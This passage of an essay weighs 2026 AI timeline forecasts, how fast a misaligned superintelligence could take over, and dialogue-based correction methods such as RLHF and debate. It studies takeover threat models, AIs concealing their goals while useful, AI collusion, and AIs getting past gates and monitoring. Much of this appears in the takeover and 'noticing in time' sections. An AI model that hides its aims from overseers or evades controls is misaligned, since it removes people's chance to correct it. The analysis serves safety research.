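In the three weeks after METR published its report on Anthropic, several prominent forecasters gave new dates for when powerful AI will arrive, ranging from 2027 to 2040. The dates differ partly because the forecasters have different milestones in mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his more exact forecast that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The AI Futures Project would call that TED-AI and uses "superintelligence" for something far more capable.

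### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone, would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR sooner than his colleagues did, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In a post that Zvi quotes, Lifland says his median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

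METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November 2026. Such an unlikely result may mean that the model has the wrong settings or leaves out something important, or that the measurement is wrong. The group looked for the explanation but reached no strong conclusions. It published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though it thinks they are very unlikely to change the main results.

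The group used several methods to estimate when SAR will arrive:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of each research task AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
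| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software alone can drive an explosion |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The extrapolation of research taste assumes that progress won't accelerate further. It still gives a date in 2027, because AI has recently been improving faster than it used to.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used productivity gains to forecast the Automated Coder, the earlier milestone at which AI could replace a company's programmers. It measures these gains as "uplift", the speedup that AI gives to programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation subtracts 1 and uses the time the remainder takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder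 would need an uplift of 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Small changes to these estimates change the date a lot. If the remainder doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction for one unusually strong model, the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027. If it doubles every five months but uplift in August was only 1.2, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2029. METR had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

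The calculation based on ECI points gives two dates for a similar reason. It gives December 2027 if staff have reported their gains accurately. If AI was contributing almost nothing a year ago, the whole speedup built up within 12 months, so the trend is steeper and the date is earlier, July 2027.

February 2027, the earliest date in the table, comes from the full AI Futures Model. The model simulates AI research many times, each time with different assumptions drawn from its authors' ranges. They kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cited in August, provide a little independent support. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only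 on tasks where someone can verify the answer.

This filtering is reasonable if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations reached a speedup of 1.7, so the February date depends on a small and unusual subset. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, such as catching up with its rivals, those simulations match the data by accident. The date also moved later when the group required the simulations to match its estimate for May 2026 too, a speedup of only 1.2.

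Anthropic's pace is also uncertain. METR's range for it is 1.3 to 3, which would put the speedup from AI between 1.24 and 2.6 if AI accounts for 80% of the increase.

The answers range from February 2027 to mid-2028, but this range understates the uncertainty. Most of the methods rely on data about one company over roughly one year, so an error in the data would push several of them in the same direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that the group's own views are based only partly on its modelling, and that the rest is judgement.

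### How the group's forecasts changed

While the authors were writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved back from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By early 2026 he had moved back further, and his median for the Automated Coder alone was late 2029. Then he reversed direction:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's |
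|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower threshold brings the date forward by about six months, so perhaps a third of his revision came from his impression of a single model.

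In August, the group estimated the date separately from time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. All three methods gave similar dates. The group took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust, and it made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Less than three months later, the METR report included a result that was almost impossible under his model, so the agreement between methods was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

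Medians also don't show how unsure some of the authors were. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. He had widened it partly because he had learned to distrust models. He had overruled the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, in favour of 2030, and he still thought 2030 was the better guess.

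The AI Futures Project also slightly changed the question it was forecasting. Until August, it hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention or other deliberate delays. It now forecasts only what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. If there is any chance that people slow AI down, these dates are earlier than the ones it would give for what will actually happen.

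The group has also compared real events with its story. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable things was going at about 65% of the story's pace. In the story, the best AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025. The real score was 74.5%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story. With more data, the group raised its overall estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

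In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that by the group's own estimate, the speedup of AI research had reached only 17% of the level in the story. The 65% average came mostly from benchmarks, data centres and other things less directly connected to what AI can do in practice. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the story. AI did improve between those two estimates, but the change is so large that much of it probably came from better information about what had been happening inside Anthropic.

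### Christiano, Cotra and Zvi

Paul Christiano, who had argued for gradual progress in 2018, gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) contains the text. He began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and decide what happens on Earth, and that nobody can stop them. His forecast is of this loss of control, not of superintelligence or extinction, though he thinks many people would quite likely die during or shortly after a takeover.

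He declined to give a precise probability because there is no quantitative model of a takeover and there are no similar past events to count. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, since he doesn't expect them to go that fast. He sees some risk even in the next six to 12 months, but thinks much of it comes later.

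A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He said the risk of a takeover in that year looks more like 10% than 1%, and is well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would significantly slow them.

Christiano's figures have risen since the summer, but it is hard to say by how much. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a catastrophic loss of control a 4% chance within one year and 15% within three. His newer estimate, "more like 10% than 1%", could be more than twice the September one-year figure or only a little above it. In his second lecture, he said that he had raised the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, based on data he had little confidence in.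 If superintelligence within a year requires such an acceleration, his two November figures imply that it happens in about half of the cases where progress keeps accelerating, and that people have longer in the other half.

He gave two main reasons for the change, METR's report and how well AI now does at research problems in mathematics and computer science, both quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). In the second lecture, he claimed that AI had produced more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also qualified this comparison, saying that machine learning is messier than mathematics and that a shortage of computing power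 for experiments holds it back more.

In his longer forecast, he said that, judging by progress since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems within four years that outperform the best humans at everything. This forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so someone who rejects the one-in-three figure for next year could still accept his case for worrying about 2030.

Cotra wrote on 6 November that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She didn't take part in METR's investigation or see the unredacted report, but in a passage quoted in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), she calls the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

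Zvi agrees that forecast dates should move closer but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to reach the end of 2028 without something close to SAR. He thinks passing the point of no return during 2027 is unlikely but realistic. He mainly complains that others were slow to believe what the companies had been saying for months. He thinks METR's report was roughly what people should have expected, so it shouldn't have changed their forecasts much.

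These forecasts support each other less than the same number of independent forecasts would. All of them rely on the same METR report, whose most informative evidence is secret. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft of Cotra's post. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI takeover as a small world, and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. It adds that even in this group, most people think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

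### Slower forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. His work on returns to research is part of the evidence that an explosion is possible, but he thinks it is far from enough to make one likely. Patel (2026) published a conversation between him and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, on 27 November. Erdil said their main disagreement is about a software-only singularity, in which the software feedback loop runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. He gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

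Kokotajlo accepts that current AI has serious weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something. But he thinks AI will be able to do all AI research before people have fixed these weaknesses, and will then fix them quickly. If Erdil is right, they will last much longer because the research will run out of data, chips or easy improvements. The estimates of r and of the need for experiments are compatible with both views.

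Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He is therefore forecasting continued progress, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities isn't huge.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the evidence behind the early dates. He says that if influential forecasts are right, AI should be able by next year to complete alone tasks that would take a person years. He thinks this is very unlikely because AI has short time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google. A company would be unlikely to dismiss its human researchers while its AI still failed one in five short tasks.

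Large surveys give later dates but are badly out of date. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The date for a 50% chance of fully automating every occupation was 2116. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't formed a stable view. The date for tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey. Surveys from 2023 also can't reflect how AI has affected AI research since then.

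The main forecasts from November 2026 look more compatible once each is next to its milestone:

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 |
| SAR | Zvi | Somewhat below 50% for 2027 |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel | By 2030 |
| Software-only singularity | Kokotajlo | Over 50% within three years |
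| Software-only singularity | Erdil | 10–20% within three years |
| Superintelligence | Christiano | About one in three within a year |
| Superintelligence | Cotra | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Full automation | Erdil | Median of 2040 |

Christiano may expect TED-AI just as soon as the AI Futures Project does. His estimate of one in three is lower than the project's 35–65%, but it is for a harder milestone over a slightly shorter period.

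### How long from automated research to superintelligence?

Few forecasters give a figure for the time from SAR to superintelligence, which is the period premise 2 is about. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave medians for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence of about one year and about two years, respectively. SAR comes between those two milestones. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder and four months after SAR. If the same proportion held, the median time from SAR to superintelligence would be about five months for Kokotajlo and about eleven for Lifland. If each round of correction takes three months, that would allow one full round on Kokotajlo's median and three on Lifland's.

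In August, the group slowed its model's takeoffs somewhat by including the time it takes to train each new AI. The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland shortened his takeoffs, mainly because AI might also speed up the design and production of chips. Halstead thought there might be bottlenecks nobody had included, so he gave a 25% chance that getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes at least six months, however fast a takeoff the model predicts.

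If SAR arrives during 2027 and TED-AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before that year ends, the November forecasts imply that the wait between the two would often be less than a year. Davidson's simple model gives about a year from November 2026 to superintelligence, but only if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

Other people describe takeoff by how much progress happens in a given time. Erdil's example of a software-only singularity is ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the usual pace. Christiano has suggested that people could see ten years of progress in one year, and MacAskill's guess was three to five years in one. During a three-month round of correction, AI would advance by what used to take five years at Erdil's pace, two and a half years at Christiano's, or about a year at MacAskill's. Nobody has yet automated AI research, so these rates have not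 been measured.

### How much weight can a date bear?

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Christiano says the most obvious mistake in his past predictions was expecting much slower progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

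One of Cotra's earlier forecasts was wrong because she underestimated algorithmic progress, according to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. She had assumed, based mainly on research into a single image-recognition task, that algorithms improve by 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about 4 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%.

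Forecasts can also be too early. Kokotajlo kept moving his dates later throughout 2025. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI, meaning AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Those dates are now arriving. Some of AI's recent results in mathematics might meet the standard in one field, but in October, AI at Anthropic was still mainly assisting human researchers.

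Forecast dates also depend heavily on whether progress keeps accelerating. To use invented numbers, suppose that in December 2026 SAR is six years away at the old pace of progress, and that AI is improving at twice that pace.

| What happens to the pace | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| It doubles every year | Mid-2028 |
| It doubles every two years | Around the end of 2028 |
| It stays at twice the old pace | Late 2029 |
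| It falls back to the old pace | Late 2032 |

A forecaster who moved from the last row to the first would forecast SAR more than four years earlier without learning anything new about how hard SAR is to build. A single report could easily prompt such a change, and the next report could reverse it.

The probability that SAR comes soon is more useful than any particular date. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree by more than a decade about when to expect full automation, but neither thinks it is safe to ignore the possibility of an explosion within three years. Even if that probability is only 10–20%, as Erdil estimates, it would be reckless to rely on a correction method that takes five years to develop. Zvi adds that a plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 is also bad, since they may well happen later.

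## How long would a superintelligence need to take over?

Suppose the takeoff is over and a superintelligence with the wrong goals exists. According to premise 3, people will lose their last chance to stop it within weeks or months, if they haven't lost it already. Arguments about this premise often run together three events:

1. People can no longer shut the AI down.
2. The AI no longer needs people.
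3. People die.

Only the first event ends the chance to correct the AI. The second affects when people die, because an AI that still needs human industry has a reason to let them live, as the AI Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

People could lose the ability to shut the AI down long before it could build its own industry. If copies of it run in many countries, or if hospitals and armies rely on it, people may be unable to switch it off even though they still run its power stations and chip factories. Evidence that an AI would need years to build its own industry therefore suggests that extinction would take years, but people could still lose control quickly.

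### Thinking while the experiment runs

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be fast partly because chips switch much faster than neurons fire. As Kraus summarises their case, machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves in minutes. But thinking faster wouldn't speed up an experiment that takes a week. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 19 years to think while it waited for the result.

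Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI could replace some experiments with simulations and extract more from existing data. They say it could also design technology with wide enough margins to work despite the remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that these methods could save a lot of time, but he doubts they would make the most advanced inventions easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

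### An advantage over whom?

To take over, an AI has to overcome everyone who would try to stop it, including people with powerful AIs. A lead large enough to do this is called a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a technological lead that the leader can keep indefinitely or even increase. The term comes up mostly in writing about rival states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, compares a country with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

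Two papers opposing a race between states give reasons such a lead might be hard to get. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that an advantage is always relative, and that against a nuclear power it would have to remove the threat of retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might dominate rivals who have only today's AI, but not rivals whose AI is just slightly behind.

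A faster takeoff also makes a quick takeover more likely, because it leaves rivals further behind. Suppose the second-best developer is six months behind. In Erdil's example of a software-only singularity, AI makes ten years of progress at the old pace in those six months. If MacAskill's guess of three to five years of progress in one year is right, the gap is only 18 to 30 months of progress at the old pace.

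The comparison with states works only partly, because threatening to retaliate against a country might not deter an AI that doesn't care about any country, and other AIs might side with that AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to collude because nobody will know how to align any of them, while Kraus thinks that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists basic questions as open, including how intelligent an AI would have to be to gain a decisive advantage and whether it could do so by persuasion alone.

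### A simulated superintelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to argue that intelligence can't make a takeover fast if the takeover depends on new physical technology. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses:

1. There are 100 real hypotheses, of which the agent already knows either 10 or 70. In most settings there are also several hundred duds, which can never lead to anything.
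2. The agent can test some hypotheses only after it has confirmed others.
3. At each step it either picks the most useful hypothesis available or picks one at random. An ordinary agent makes the best choice 10% of the time and a superintelligent one 90% of the time.
4. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one, however intelligent the agent is.
5. The clock stops when the agent has made all the gains it can find.

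In two of the six settings, Luuk added gates, which are compulsory approvals that slow down ten important tests. These are the average times over 100 runs:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge in place, three duds per real hypothesis | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, little knowledge, nine duds per real hypothesis | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
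| The same with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, little knowledge, nine duds per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| The same with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The first two rows differ only in the duds. Adding them raises the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times because the ordinary agent wastes more time, but the superintelligent agent doesn't finish any sooner. Luuk correctly concludes that an AI can be much faster than people at a task and still take a long time over it.

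The size of the advantage is less informative, because it follows from the skill levels Luuk chose. If a share r of the available hypotheses is useful, an agent with skill b picks a useful one with probability b + (1 − b)r. The superintelligent agent has a skill of 0.9 and the ordinary one has 0.1. When half the hypotheses are useful, their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, a ratio of 1.7. The ratio approaches 9 when almost none are useful, and it can't go higher. Luuk also tried less skilled agents, and the superintelligent agent was 82 times as fast as the weakest of them in the physical setting. Nobody knows where human scientists belong on this scale, so the simulation doesn't show how much faster than people a real superintelligence would be.

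Whether there is time for correction depends on how long the AI takes, not on how much faster it is than someone else. In the physical setting without gates, the superintelligent agent needs about as long as ten tests take. If a test takes a day, that is ten days. If a test takes a month, it is ten months, which is enough for three full rounds of correction at three months each. We can't tell from the simulation which test length is more realistic. Luuk's view that important breakthroughs take months or years is based on real science. In drug development, for example, making a molecule takes days to weeks and testing its toxicity takes weeks to months.

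Even the figure of ten tests depends on the design, in which the agents run one test at a time and each test settles one hypothesis. If five of the tests could run at once, and the other five needed only their results, an AI with enough laboratories could run all ten in two batches. Luuk replies that running experiments in parallel doesn't make any single experiment shorter, and that some have to wait for the results of others. Both points are true, but the AI in this example would still finish in a fifth of the time.

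One experiment might also settle several hypotheses. Luuk thinks this would add little, since his best agents already use close to the minimum number of tests. But the minimum is that high only because each test in the simulation settles a single hypothesis. He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out. An AI might also be able to take over after making only some of the possible discoveries.

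Luuk's conclusion therefore depends on an assumption the simulation can't test, that a takeover requires a long series of slow experiments that nobody can shorten or skip. Some science is like this; physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and didn't detect it until 2012. But Luuk accepts that a purely digital takeover could be fast, and that the AI wouldn't have to wait for discoveries if existing knowledge is enough. He also counts anything over a couple of weeks as slow, so a takeover he calls slow could still fit premise 3.

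Luuk mainly recommends limiting what AI systems can do, for example by requiring several people to approve critical actions. In the digital setting, gates made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But they delayed the superintelligent agent by only 41 units of time, compared with 56 for the ordinary agent. The simulation also doesn't let agents get around the gates. Luuk grants that if a superintelligence could get past any such control, alignment would be the only protection left.

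### Factories that build factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree that experiments and equipment would hold AI back, but they still expect AI to compress decades of technological progress into years or months, which they call a technology explosion. In their simple model, research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. They raise this requirement to 10,000-fold to be cautious and to allow for physical limits. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own software research, but research effort still grows ten-million-fold.

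This result depends on how well thinking can replace physical work. Their calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more thinking always helps. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of laboratories would eventually stop progress from speeding up, just as a shortage of chips could in AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could plan each experiment very carefully, and that fields such as mathematics hardly need experiments.

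A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual pace. At that pace, a technology that an AI needed for a takeover would take two years to develop instead of 20, which leaves time for eight rounds of correction. If the technology would otherwise have taken only 30 months, it would take three months, which leaves time for one round.

Inventions also take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories produce more robots and factories with little human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast this could go in several ways. New power stations and high-tech factories currently take about one to three years to build, not counting permits, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and used three quarters of their capacity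 to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots that worked almost around the clock might pay for themselves in under six months, so their number could double about that quickly. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, which suggests that machines might eventually grow that fast. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* thinks such estimates may be too short for solar-powered factories because of the energy required.

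The following table starts from 100,000 humanoid robots, which is roughly how many MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed companies had ever built.

| Doubling time | 10 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 17 years | 33 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | 7 months | 13 months |
| 1 week | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |

The first two rows assume current technology, and the last two assume large advances. Nobody knows how many robots an AI would need to operate without people. A billion could replace much of human labour, but far fewer might be able to maintain a few power stations and data centres. The AI would also eventually have to replace its chips, which means running chip factories and everything that supplies them.

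Other infrastructure also takes time. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that companies can install computers fairly quickly, but power grids, substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that this can limit which AI a company can run, even if its software research continues unhindered. An AI might therefore know how to build a better successor years before there is enough electricity to power that successor.

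A superintelligence is therefore unlikely to become independent of people within weeks, unless it already has an industry far more advanced than today's. But it might become impossible to shut down in that time.

### Waiting for people to hand over control

An AI doesn't have to build or seize what people give it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses how quickly people will do so. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool is diffusion.

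Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow wherever mistakes are costly. In passages quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they describe a hospital tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in practice. They add that AlphaZero and self-driving cars both improve through practice, but AlphaZero learned in hours, while the cars took over two decades because developers couldn't safely let them practise on a large scale. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argued that even a capable AI gains power in the real world only through the choices of people and institutions.

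If they are right, the first superintelligence may appear before AI runs much of the world, and it may have to earn people's trust first. But their essay doesn't estimate how long a hostile superintelligence would need to take over. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they consider superintelligence, as it is usually described, an incoherent idea.

The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users, rather than the most careful, will determine how fast AI spreads. It is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures show that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion hasn't given it control of anything, so the surveys are weaker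 evidence of how soon AI will gain power.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but the AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI can become good at solving problems only through slow practice in the real world. If so, an AI developed entirely inside a data centre might be brilliant at AI research but clumsy at politics. But ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day when the AI Futures Project wrote its reply, which is a lot of practice with people, though not at running an organisation.

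### Noticing in time

Suppose a company finishes a superintelligence in January 2030, people can shut it down until January 2032, and it depends on their power stations until 2036. If each round of correction takes three months, people have time for eight rounds before they lose control. If nobody notices anything wrong until October 2031, they have time for only one. If they notice in 2033, it is too late to correct the AI, even though it will need their power stations for another three years.

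An AI that needs people has a good reason to hide its aims. The more helpful it seems, the more work people will give it and the harder it will be to do without, so a long period in which it needs people could make their position worse. Power station workers could in theory stop the AI by refusing to run the stations, but they would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do, and accept the loss of everything else that runs on electricity.

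How much a delay helps depends on how likely people are to discover the AI's real goals. If the chance is 5% each month, it is 14% within three months and 71% within two years. If the AI can defeat every test, the chance stays close to zero however long people wait. Kraus suggests having cheaper AIs continuously check a powerful AI's memory and messages for signs of bad intentions. The AI Futures Project also supports such controls, but mainly while AI is close to human level. It compares relying on these controls later to using ordinary computer security against a state intelligence agency.

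To correct a fault they had discovered in a superintelligence, developers would have to retrain it and check the result while it was trying to mislead them. Shutting it down and going back to weaker systems would probably be safer. Even a short delay before a takeover would then be valuable, since people may need only days to switch off an AI they can still control, and doing so would give them more time to correct the fault.

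### Failed attempts as warnings

An AI might reveal its goals by trying to take over too early and failing. A superintelligence would be less likely to misjudge its chances, so such warnings would mostly come before the third interval. They would help by making people stop or slow down before that interval began.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect much from warnings, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus says a claim that broad would need a book of its own. He also finds parts of their story about Sable implausible, such as intelligence agencies blaming its cyberattacks on human hackers and nobody suspecting an AI of starting the plague. He argues that by the time an AI is that capable, people may already have seen AI cause job losses, scams and perhaps attacks, and they would be more suspicious.

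Once people suspect an AI, they still have to respond to the right fault. In *AI 2027*, the company detects that Agent-4 is working against it, but makes quick changes that remove only the warning signs. If developers delete every AI that tries to take over too early and keep building others in the same way, they may end up with AIs that wait longer before trying. A warning is more useful if it persuades governments or companies to pause. Even a clumsy response that delayed the next system by a year would allow four more rounds of correction, and researchers would know what kind of fault to look for.

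## How do dialogue-based approaches correct an AI system?

Once developers know what kind of fault to look for, they still have to change how the AI behaves. They do much of this through dialogue-based approaches, which are methods that involve some kind of exchange. People rate an AI's answers, another AI criticises them, two AIs argue in front of a judge, or developers write down principles and train the AI to apply them. Companies often use several of these methods on one model.

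Since a lasting correction normally requires more training, the exchange is useful mainly because it shows what the training should change.

### Ratings, critiques and written principles

In RLHF, the model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer. The model then practises on new requests, and training strengthens whatever the second network scores highly. Each choice gives little information, since it doesn't explain what was wrong with the rejected answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that human ratings are also expensive. Companies usually collect them in advance, so they may cover answers that the current model would no longer give. Having another AI do the rating is cheaper,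 but the model can learn to exploit that AI's mistakes.

A critique is informative because it identifies the flaw. Elasky and colleagues review earlier experiments in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

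Written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, are meant to cover situations that nobody has rated. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company taught Astra to understand the Model Spec by having it work through many varied examples of the principles in practice. A model that reasons before it answers can then consider which principle fits a new case. OpenAI wants this to produce judgement that works outside the training examples. A correction must also work outside them if it is to survive in a more capable AI.

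### Debate before a judge

Raters have trouble with answers they can't understand. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested a way around this in *AI safety via debate* (2018):

1. Two equally capable AIs give opposing answers to a question.
2. They take turns to argue, and each points out flaws in what the other has said.
3. The argument narrows to a single disputed point, small enough for a person to check.
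4. The person decides who is right, and training rewards the winner.

In a debate, two AIs argue before a judge about a question such as whether a 300-page bridge design is safe. The judge can't check every page, but if one AI claims that page 212 understates the load on a cable and the other denies it, the judge may only have to check one multiplication. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that AIs learn to tell the truth. "AI safety via debate" proposes using the method during training, on the view that an unaligned AI's behaviour and incentives would be difficult to repair afterwards.

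Debate can fail when a false argument is obfuscated, meaning it has a flaw that neither AI can find with the computing power available. A dishonest debater can use such arguments to avoid losing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a newer version of debate designed to prevent this. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it can express doubt without finding the flaw. This version works only for questions where slightly different estimates wouldn't change the answer much.

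Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also describe what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI trained by debate. In their example, the AI does research inside an AI company. One copy works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a report. The developer then resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

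1. Training has continued until neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the AI gives bad answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
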